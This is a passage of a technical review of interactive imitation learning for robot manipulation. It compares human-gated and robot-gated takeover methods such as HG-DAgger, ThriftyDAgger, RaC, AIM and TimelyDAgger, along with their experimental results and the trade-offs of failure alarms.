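In Zhu and colleagues' system, the operator controls the robot's hands with motion-tracking gloves. The commands are absolute, so a mismatch between the operator's hand and the robot's at takeover would make the robot's hand jump, as with a leader arm. For example, if a robot finger is bent 30 degrees and the operator's is bent 70 degrees, the robot's finger would jump 40 degrees.

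Before takeover, an interface therefore shows the operator's pose next to the robot's so that the operator can match it. The software then blends out any remaining mismatch in the hand over 2 seconds:

$$q_{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{held}} + \alpha\,q_{\text{operator}}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{s}{2},\,1\right)$$

Here $q_{\text{held}}$ is the last hand command before the takeover, $q_{\text{operator}}$ is the operator's live command, and $s$ is the number of seconds since the takeover. The table shows what happens in the example if the operator keeps their finger at 70 degrees.

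| Time since takeover | Operator's share $\alpha$ | Executed command | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0% | 30° | 70° |
| 0.5 s | 25% | 40° | 70° |
| 1 s | 50% | 50° | 70° |
| 2 s | 100% | 70° | 70° |

The recorded label is always the operator's live command, even though the robot executes a blended command. Training on the blended commands instead would teach the novice to imitate the slow transition, which still contains part of the novice's last command before the takeover.

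But the recorded images and joint positions show the results of the blended commands. After half a second, the hand has received a command of 40 degrees, but the label is 70. A novice that reproduces this label would command the finger to 70 degrees immediately. The robot limits each joint command to a change of 10 degrees per step, at 30 steps a second, so the command could go from 40 to 70 degrees in a tenth of a second. The same change took 1.5 seconds during the correction. If the fingers are holding something, the faster movement might make them drop it.

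The operator also has only partial control during the blend. If they bend their finger another 20 degrees after half a second, the command to the robot initially changes by only 5 degrees. This could lead them to overcorrect, a problem Kelly and colleagues also feared with DAgger's random switching between expert and novice. The operator could avoid this by holding still until the blend ends, but up to 60 of the labels used to train the novice would then record a pause.

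How much this matters depends on the alignment. With a mismatch of 4 degrees instead of 40, the label and the executed command never differ by more than 4 degrees if the operator holds still. Zhu and colleagues didn't test recording the executed command instead, or takeovers without the return, the alignment or the blend, so their results apply to the procedure as a whole.

### What the corrections achieved

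After taking over, the operator finishes the episode, whereas in HG-DAgger they would hand back control once the robot was safe. Each correction therefore shows how to complete the rest of the task, but the novice can't make later mistakes in that episode. If the novice usually fails early, most corrections will also start early until a later round produces a better novice.

Each task started with 200 demonstrations and a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ fine-tuned on them. Operators then collected two rounds of 50 corrections for each of the four tasks that allowed it. After each round, Zhu and colleagues retrained from the original $\pi_{0.5}$, drawing half of each batch from the newest corrections and half from all earlier data. If episodes are about equally long, first-round training samples each correction about four times as often as each demonstration. Second-round training samples each new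 correction about five times as often as each demonstration or first-round correction.

The corrected policies for picking up a marker, removing its cap and writing a word succeeded in all 20 tests, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 86% at 95% confidence. Passing the marker from one hand to the other was harder. Success rose from 10% to 65% after the first round, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001), and then to 70%, or one more successful test.

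Zhu and colleagues also trained policies on the same total number of episodes using only demonstrations, a comparison missing from the main experiments of the VLA studies in the previous section. The policies trained with corrections did better on all four tasks after both rounds. But the researchers estimated that 100 corrections take 3.9 hours of operator time, while 100 demonstrations take 2.0 hours. A comparison with equal operator time would therefore match 100 corrections with about 195 additional demonstrations.

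After the second round of corrections on the hand-to-hand task, Zhu and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning and reached 100% success with 150 more episodes, which took about 1.8 hours of operator time. Spending the same time on more corrections improved success only slightly, to about 75%.

### Genie Centurion: when going back helps

None of these results isolates the effect of returning the robot to an earlier state. The best evidence on this comes from *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), which describes a similar system built at the robotics company AgiBot. The system stores the robot's states from the last 3 seconds. When the operator presses a button, it sends those states back as commands in reverse order, so the robot retraces its path. The operator can then move objects around to add variety before demonstrating the correct action with VR controllers.

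Wang and colleagues compared Genie Centurion with ordinary demonstrations and with "adversarial" ones, in which a second person disturbed the objects. All three methods used the same number of recorded trajectories, and the first 20 for Genie Centurion were ordinary demonstrations. Each score is the average share of a task's steps that the policy completed over 50 tests.

| Task | Trajectories | Ordinary demonstrations | Adversarial demonstrations | Genie Centurion |
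|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling a sandwich | 120 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Inserting a connector | 60 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Heating food in a microwave | 80 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Typing | 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

These are large gains, but they come from the whole system, in which operators could also take over without rewinding. A separate experiment on the sandwich task compared the two kinds of takeover. Direct takeovers led to a higher score when the starting policy had a 20% success rate (0.69, against 0.50 for rewinding), but rewinding did better when the starting policy had an 80% success rate (0.91 against 0.84).

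Wang and colleagues explain that a weak policy benefits from seeing how to recover from failures. Once the policy fails less often, rewinding the robot keeps failed attempts out of the corrections and improves the policy's chances of getting a step right the first time. Their explanation seems plausible, but they tested only one task and don't appear to have repeated the training.

The better scores at each stage, 0.69 and 0.91, also exactly match the main sandwich experiment's results after its first and last rounds of takeovers, including the stated spread. The main experiment therefore probably started with direct takeovers and added rewinding later, in which case much of Genie Centurion's advantage over demonstrations came from direct takeovers. Zhu and colleagues returned the robot to an earlier state before takeover from the first round, even on the hand-to-hand task with its 10% success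 rate. Direct takeovers might have taught that policy more, if the operators could have performed them cleanly with 20-joint hands.

### RaC: teaching the robot to go back

When software moves the robot back, the novice doesn't learn to do so. If the novice later makes the same mistake without an operator, it has no example of how to return and try again. *RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) has the operator drive the robot back and adds the recording to the training data.

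In every takeover, the operator first returns the robot to a familiar state (the recovery) and then completes the current step of the task (the correction). For example, if a hanger misses a shirt's collar, the operator pulls the hanger back and then inserts it again. To show which positions are familiar, the software overlays a map of where the grippers spent time in the original demonstrations. The episode ends after the correction, so the policy never continues from a state that the operator set up. As in HG-DAgger, training leaves out the robot's own actions, except in episodes it completed without help.

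Hu and colleagues argue that going back is easier to learn than going forward. The hanger has to enter the collar precisely, but it can start from many positions above the shirt. A policy that can return to one of them gets another attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the policy always manages to go back, the chance of success within $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.6$, the formula gives 60% for one attempt, 84% for two and 94% for three. If the policy goes back successfully only 90% of the time, the figure for three attempts falls to 89%. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but a policy that misjudges a particular shirt may fail the same way each time.

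With 5 hours of data, RaC hung up shirts successfully in 78.3% of 60 tests. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours. The two systems used different robots and policies, so the data may not explain the whole difference. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, RaC matched the performance of training on full demonstrations with at most half as much human data, and it consistently beat HG-DAgger. These comparisons leave out the time operators spent watching episodes in which they didn't intervene.

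The recorded data support the explanation that recoveries account for the difference. In a simulated assembly task, RaC's takeovers contained one to two frames of correction for every frame of recovery, compared with three to ten when operators didn't have to return the robot to an earlier state first. In a separate test, ending the episode after a takeover worked better than letting the policy continue.

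Hu and colleagues also found that policies from later rounds made more recoveries and succeeded more often. They compare this to language models that improve by spending longer on a problem. But the later policies had also trained on more data, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retrying.

### What can't be undone

Returning the robot to an earlier state requires a robot that can stop and reverse, and objects that either haven't changed or can be restored. Slow pick-and-place work often meets both conditions. If a gripper has put a slice of bread in the wrong place, playing its movements backward may even pick the slice up again, if it hasn't slid away. But if the robot has pushed a box, backing away doesn't move the box back, and no reset can undo a spill or repair a broken glass.

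Driving usually meets neither condition. At 5 m/s, going back 5 seconds means reversing 25 meters, and at 30 m/s it means reversing 150 meters on a road where the other cars have moved on. The car would also have to regain its earlier speed before the expert could demonstrate what to do at that moment.

In simulation, software can return the robot and every object to an earlier state. *VR-DAgger* used this to let operators correct recorded failures, and in *SimPT* (2026) a planning program resumes from saved states. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead resets the simulator and replays the robot's actions up to the mistake. It then checks that the objects are within 2 mm of where they were in the original run, because small differences can change what the policy does next.

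Restoring a state also lets researchers collect several corrections of the same failure. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected ten corrections for each of 240 failures by a simulated robot running $\pi_{0.5}$. They started each correction at a random moment in the short interval when the failure began, rather than at a safe point before it. A policy trained only on these corrections recovered from new failures 29.4 percentage points more often than one given the same amount of further training on demonstrations.

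After training on corrections alone, however, the robot's success rate from ordinary starting positions was 30.0 points lower than before. Mixing in demonstrations reduced this loss to 16.5 points but also made the robot somewhat less able to recover. When the robot had less time to finish, adding demonstrations hardly helped. Its success rate fell by 30.9 points, compared with 33.2 for corrections alone.

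## Human takeover compared with takeover triggered by the robot

Returning a robot to an earlier state can make up for a late takeover, but with a human gate, one person still has to watch one robot the whole time to notice the mistake. That person may also take over when a correction teaches the novice little, for example so early that much of the correction shows what the novice can already do.

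A robot gate lets the supervisor do something else until an alarm sounds. The alarm then has to do the noticing.

### ThriftyDAgger: novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger (2021) is an early and influential robot-gated method. It requests human help when a state is unfamiliar or when the novice seems likely to fail there. It measures unfamiliarity, which Hoque and colleagues call novelty, by training five networks and averaging the variance of their actions. This measure is much like HG-DAgger's doubt.

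Like doubt, novelty can be low at a bottleneck, where the novice may still fail. ThriftyDAgger therefore also trains a network $Q$ to estimate the chance that the novice will reach the goal, slightly reduced for goals further away, and defines

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q(s,a)$$

The person takes over if either score is too high:

$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta_h \quad \text{or} \quad \text{Risk}(s,a_r) > \beta_h$$

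Control returns to the novice only when its action $a_r$ is close to the person's action $a_h$ and the risk is low:

$$\|a_r - a_h\|^2 < \delta_r \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Risk}(s,a_r) < \beta_r$$

The supervisor chooses a target switching rate, such as 1% of steps, instead of setting these four thresholds directly. At that rate, if the novice has visited 5,000 states, the software sets $\delta_h$ and $\beta_h$ so that 50 of those states exceed each one. It sets $\beta_r$ to the median risk, so a person who takes over keeps control until the situation is safer than half of the states the novice has visited. The target therefore limits how often people take over, but not how long they keep control.

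The comparison with HG-DAgger used a simulated task in which an arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Both methods started with the same 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps.

| | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 124 | 84 |
| Human actions during takeovers | 1,705 | 4,153 |
| Successful training episodes | 83 of 83 | 76 of 86 |
| Success of the trained novice alone | 57 of 100 | 73 of 100 |

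ThriftyDAgger produced a better novice than HG-DAgger but used 2.4 times as many human actions, so the result doesn't show that it chose better moments for takeover. In a block-stacking task it again used more human actions, and its novice succeeded in 52 of 100 tests, against 56 for HG-DAgger. When a physical robot had to route a cable around pegs, the amounts of human data were similar (347 actions and 301). ThriftyDAgger's novice succeeded in 12 of 15 tests and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

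Both scores seem to be necessary. Without either novelty or risk, success on the ring task fell from 73% to 49%.

### What continuous supervision costs

Whether ThriftyDAgger saved its supervisor any work depends on what counts as work. Hoque and colleagues define the burden of an episode as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $I$ the number of human actions in each one, and $L$ the time lost in switching to the robot and back, measured in steps. Two takeovers of 15 actions each, with 10 steps lost each time, give a burden of 50.

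On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger required 40 fewer takeovers than HG-DAgger but 2,448 more human actions. By this formula, it reduced the burden only if each switch counted as more than 61 steps. But the formula omits the burden of watching, which robot gating is meant to reduce, and HG-DAgger's supervisor had to watch all 10,000 steps. If watching counts as much as controlling, ThriftyDAgger was less of a burden unless each switch counted as more than about 70 steps.

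In a user study that measured this burden more directly, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime called them to a robot that needed help. Robots that needed help at the same time waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots and didn't play. Besides ThriftyDAgger, the study included SafeDAgger, which calls for help when it predicts a large discrepancy between the novice's and the expert's actions, and LazyDAgger, a variant that returns control less readily.

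| | Tasks completed | Human actions | Time controlling robots | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 198 | 533 s | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 234 | 448 s | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 220 | 415 s | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 179 | 365 s | 33.0 |

HG-DAgger also held people's attention for a total of 793 seconds while they weren't controlling a robot. Part of that time is an artifact, because displaying three robots at once slowed the simulation. Participants found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more mentally demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. They struggled to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger, and SafeDAgger kept interrupting their game.

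A robot gate isn't automatically better than a human one. Robots using SafeDAgger completed fewer tasks than those using HG-DAgger, and those using LazyDAgger completed the same number. The study measured how much people and robots accomplished together, not how well a novice would learn from the corrections. Its use of simulated arms also favored robot gating, because a simulated arm can wait in a queue without harm.

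### Learning the person's takeover rule

Novelty and risk are proxies for when a person would want to step in. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) instead trains a network to predict this. Bolei Zhou's group, which also developed HACO and PVP, presented AIM at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

AIM starts with one or two human-gated episodes. For each recorded human action $a_h$, it also computes what the current novice would do, $a_r$. It then trains a score $Q^I$ with the loss

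$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|Q^I(s,a_h)+1|^2 + f(a_r,a_h)\,|Q^I(s,a_r)-1|^2\,\right]$$

where $f$ is 1 if the two actions differ by more than a set amount and 0 otherwise. The score should therefore be $-1$ for what the person would do and $+1$ for a clear departure from it. These signs are the reverse of PVP's, because a high score here predicts a takeover. As in PVP, a second term spreads the scores to earlier steps, which can trigger a request before the mistake happens. Without that term, success in the MetaDrive driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

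The novice requests help when the current state's score is in the top 5% of scores for the states it has visited. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* argues that requests become rarer as the novice improves, because its scores fall. But the threshold is a percentile of those same scores, so it falls too. Requests become rarer only if the novice reaches safer states than those in its history. This seems to have happened in the experiments, where the rate of requests declined.

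The main comparison gave each method 2,000 steps of the expert's attention, counting every step that a human-gated expert had to watch.

| MetaDrive | Expert actions recorded | Total steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

This is a fairer budget than an equal number of labels if the expert's time is the scarce resource. Under it, AIM recorded twice as many expert actions as HG-DAgger, which explains some of its advantage. ThriftyDAgger recorded slightly more than AIM and did much worse, so when AIM requested help probably mattered too.

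But a trained network played the expert in place of a person, and for the human-gated methods it took over whenever its action differed enough from the novice's. AIM learned essentially that rule, which is much more consistent than a person's judgment. Someone who waits to see whether the car will recover, or who looks away for a moment, would give AIM less reliable examples.

### TimelyDAgger: an alarm that learns from each takeover

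*TimelyDAgger*, from September 2026, treats the timing of takeover as a choice about training data. It monitors a VLA policy's internal features, a long list of numbers that the policy computes from the images and the instruction and passes to the part that generates actions. The camera image can change long before the robot needs help, while the actions may become erratic only after it has made a mistake.

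The method extracts the features from successful demonstrations and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. The alarm score is the part of a new feature vector $z$ that these directions can't explain:

$$s = \|(I-P)(z-\mu)\|$$

Here $\mu$ is the average feature vector and $P$ projects onto the main directions. For example, suppose there are three features with an average of zero, and the demonstrations vary only in the first two. The vector $(4, 1, 0.2)$ then has a score of 0.2, and $(1, 1, 3)$ has a score of 3. A vector of $(50, 1, 0.2)$ would also score 0.2, even if the first feature never came near 50 in the demonstrations, so the alarm can miss extreme values in directions in which the demonstrations vary.

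To set the initial threshold, the software takes the highest score from each of a set of successful runs and chooses a level that only a small share of them exceed. When the score crosses the threshold, the expert takes over and completes the episode. The first few expert actions then determine how the threshold moves:

- If the expert first undoes the robot's motion, the alarm probably came too late, and the threshold goes down.
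- If the expert doesn't undo anything and the policy would have acted much as the expert did, the alarm probably came too early, and the threshold goes up.
- Otherwise it stays the same.

The update is

$$\gamma_{\text{new}} = \gamma\, e^{-\beta y}$$

with $y = 1$ for a late alarm, $-1$ for an early one and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 10 and $\beta = 0.1$, a late alarm lowers it to 9.05 and an early one raises it to 11.05. The rule is only a rough guide, since an expert might move the arm back out of habit or to get a better view. On the two tasks where the researchers compared a moving threshold with a fixed one, the moving one led to higher success.

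### How much the moment of takeover matters

The clearest evidence comes from a simulated task in which a robot opens a drawer, grasps an object and places it at a target. The object lay in an unfamiliar pose, so the policy needed help with the grasp but not with the drawer. The researchers had a programmed expert take over at one of six fixed steps and trained a separate copy of the policy for each, always on the same number of expert actions. The trained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% of the time when it had taken over at step 80.

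With an immediate takeover, the expert uses many of its actions to open the drawer, which the policy can already do. A later takeover also yields shorter recordings, so the same number of actions covers more episodes. If a full demonstration takes 160 steps, a budget of 3,200 actions allows 20 full demonstrations or 40 corrections that start at step 80. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on more object positions. The budget does not count the time the robot takes to reach step 80 or the work of resetting the scene.

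Takeovers triggered by TimelyDAgger's own alarm led to 66% success in what appears to be the same task, compared with 42% for full demonstrations. The fixed takeover at step 80 had a higher success rate than both.

The main experiments covered 15 pairs of a task and a VLA policy. All methods again had the same number of expert actions. Diff-DAgger, another robot-gated method, bases its alarm on the training loss of a diffusion policy.

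| | Average success | Settings in which it beat full demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Additional full demonstrations | 49% | – |
| Human-gated baseline | 47% | 3 of 15 |
| Diff-DAgger | 52% | 7 of 15 |
| TimelyDAgger | 70% | 15 of 15 |

TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 settings. The human-gated baseline had a lower success rate than training on additional full demonstrations in 12 settings. Ten of those 12 gaps were 9 percentage points or less. Even with 100 tests per policy, a gap that small could be due to chance in any one setting, but together the gaps suggest a real disadvantage.

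However, the disadvantage is not evidence against human judgment, because no human made the takeovers. A programmed expert made the corrections, starting only after a rule detected a failure. A person who sees a gripper approaching an object at the wrong angle can step in before it misses. Under the rule, the expert takes over after the miss, so the recording starts with repairs. The simulations therefore test late takeover, which also hurt HG-DAgger when Zhu, Meger and Dudek delayed their programmed expert.

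The tasks may also favor TimelyDAgger, since only one known stage had changed in each. The best data for such a task shows that stage done correctly. A robot that fails in many unpredictable ways might gain more from recordings of repairs, as in RaC.

The ranking was different on a physical robot, which had to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board that had moved. The human-gated method beat additional full demonstrations at both new board positions, and TimelyDAgger beat both. *TimelyDAgger* attributes the human-gated method's lower performance to late takeovers, after which the expert had to realign the connector. The results come from "selected sequences" of 30 consecutive trials, and the paper doesn't explain how the sequences were selected, so the size of the differences deserves little weight.

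### A comparison with a real operator

Human gating did better in a larger physical experiment. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compared an operator's own takeovers with automatic ones on seven two-armed tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box. The automatic gate finds moments from successful runs that resemble the current camera images, and compares the actions taken then with the ones the policy proposes. If the images or the actions match poorly twice in a row, the gate gives control to the operator. It then keeps checking the policy's proposals and returns control to the policy when they match again.

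| | Average success | Additional operator control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30.9% | – |
| Additional full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Operator decides, two rounds | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Gate decides, two rounds | 80.0% | 123 s |

With 25 tests per task, the operator's takeovers beat additional demonstrations on four of the seven tasks and by 12.6 points overall. The automatic gate beat the operator on five tasks and overall. Both overall differences are larger than chance in the tests would usually produce (p ≈ 0.015 for each), but these p-values don't account for variation between training runs.

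Tang and Zhi attribute the automatic gate's advantage mainly to the hand-back. An operator who has to press a button to return control often keeps it longer than necessary and records movements that the policy already handles. If they are right, combining human takeover with automatic hand-back might provide much of the benefit. Their experiment didn't test this because the automatic gate made both decisions. The times in the table exclude time spent watching the robot, so they understate how much operator time the human gate takes.

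### When the robot misses a failure

In a human-gated system, a supervisor who overlooks a mistake may still notice its consequences a few seconds later. In a robot-gated system, the supervisor may be in another room or helping another robot. If an alarm is missed, the robot may keep pushing against a jammed part or drop what it is holding.

The ThriftyDAgger experiments give some idea of how often this happens. Across the ring, block and cable tasks, 21 of 227 training episodes failed under ThriftyDAgger's gate, compared with 1 of 228 under HG-DAgger, where a person was watching and almost always rescued the attempt. Some of the 21 failures may have come from alarms that were too late for the person to finish in time, rather than from missed alarms.

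Newer alarms also miss failures. On a stove task with a physical robot, the best monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. It also raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. At those rates, if a robot failed in 10 of 100 attempts, the monitor would miss about three failures, and about 11 of its 18 or 19 alarms would be false. The samples are small, but the example shows why lowering the threshold isn't a simple solution, since it would catch more failures but also cause more interruptions.

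In Tang and Zhi's comparison of gates, LazyDAgger detected only 40% of failures after someone moved a box by 5 cm, and it raised false alarms in 80% of normal runs. Their own gate made no errors in ten runs of each kind, though a gate that misses a quarter of failures could still detect ten out of ten by chance.

An accurate alarm can also come too late. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted simulated attempts from saved points to find out when success was still possible. Of 66 failed attempts by one VLA policy, only 14 contained a point from which the policy had an estimated chance of success of at least 50% if it continued. Allowing a scripted recovery, in which the arm let go and backed away, raised this number to 34. A person who took over in time could probably rescue more.

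Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms are acceptable if every alarm stops the attempt and resets the scene. Suppose that 5 of 100 attempts fail, that stopping a failure immediately saves half the resources needed for a reset, and that interrupting a good attempt wastes slightly more than a full reset uses. The savings then offset only about two false alarms. In their simulations, even if a detector caught every failure, false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts would outweigh the savings. The trade-off is different when an alarm calls a person, but the same problem arises when failures are rare. The 2026 paper *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* recommends using a failure monitor alongside other safeguards, such as hardware limits or higher-level supervision.

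A missed alarm also affects training, because nobody records a correction. In TimelyDAgger, an episode without an alarm leaves the threshold unchanged, even if the robot failed. Early alarms can therefore raise the threshold, and the failures missed as a result don't lower it again. ThriftyDAgger is less prone to this because its risk network also learns from the novice's unassisted attempts, including whether they reached the goal. Checking whether they did is easy to automate in a simulator, but may require a person on a physical robot.
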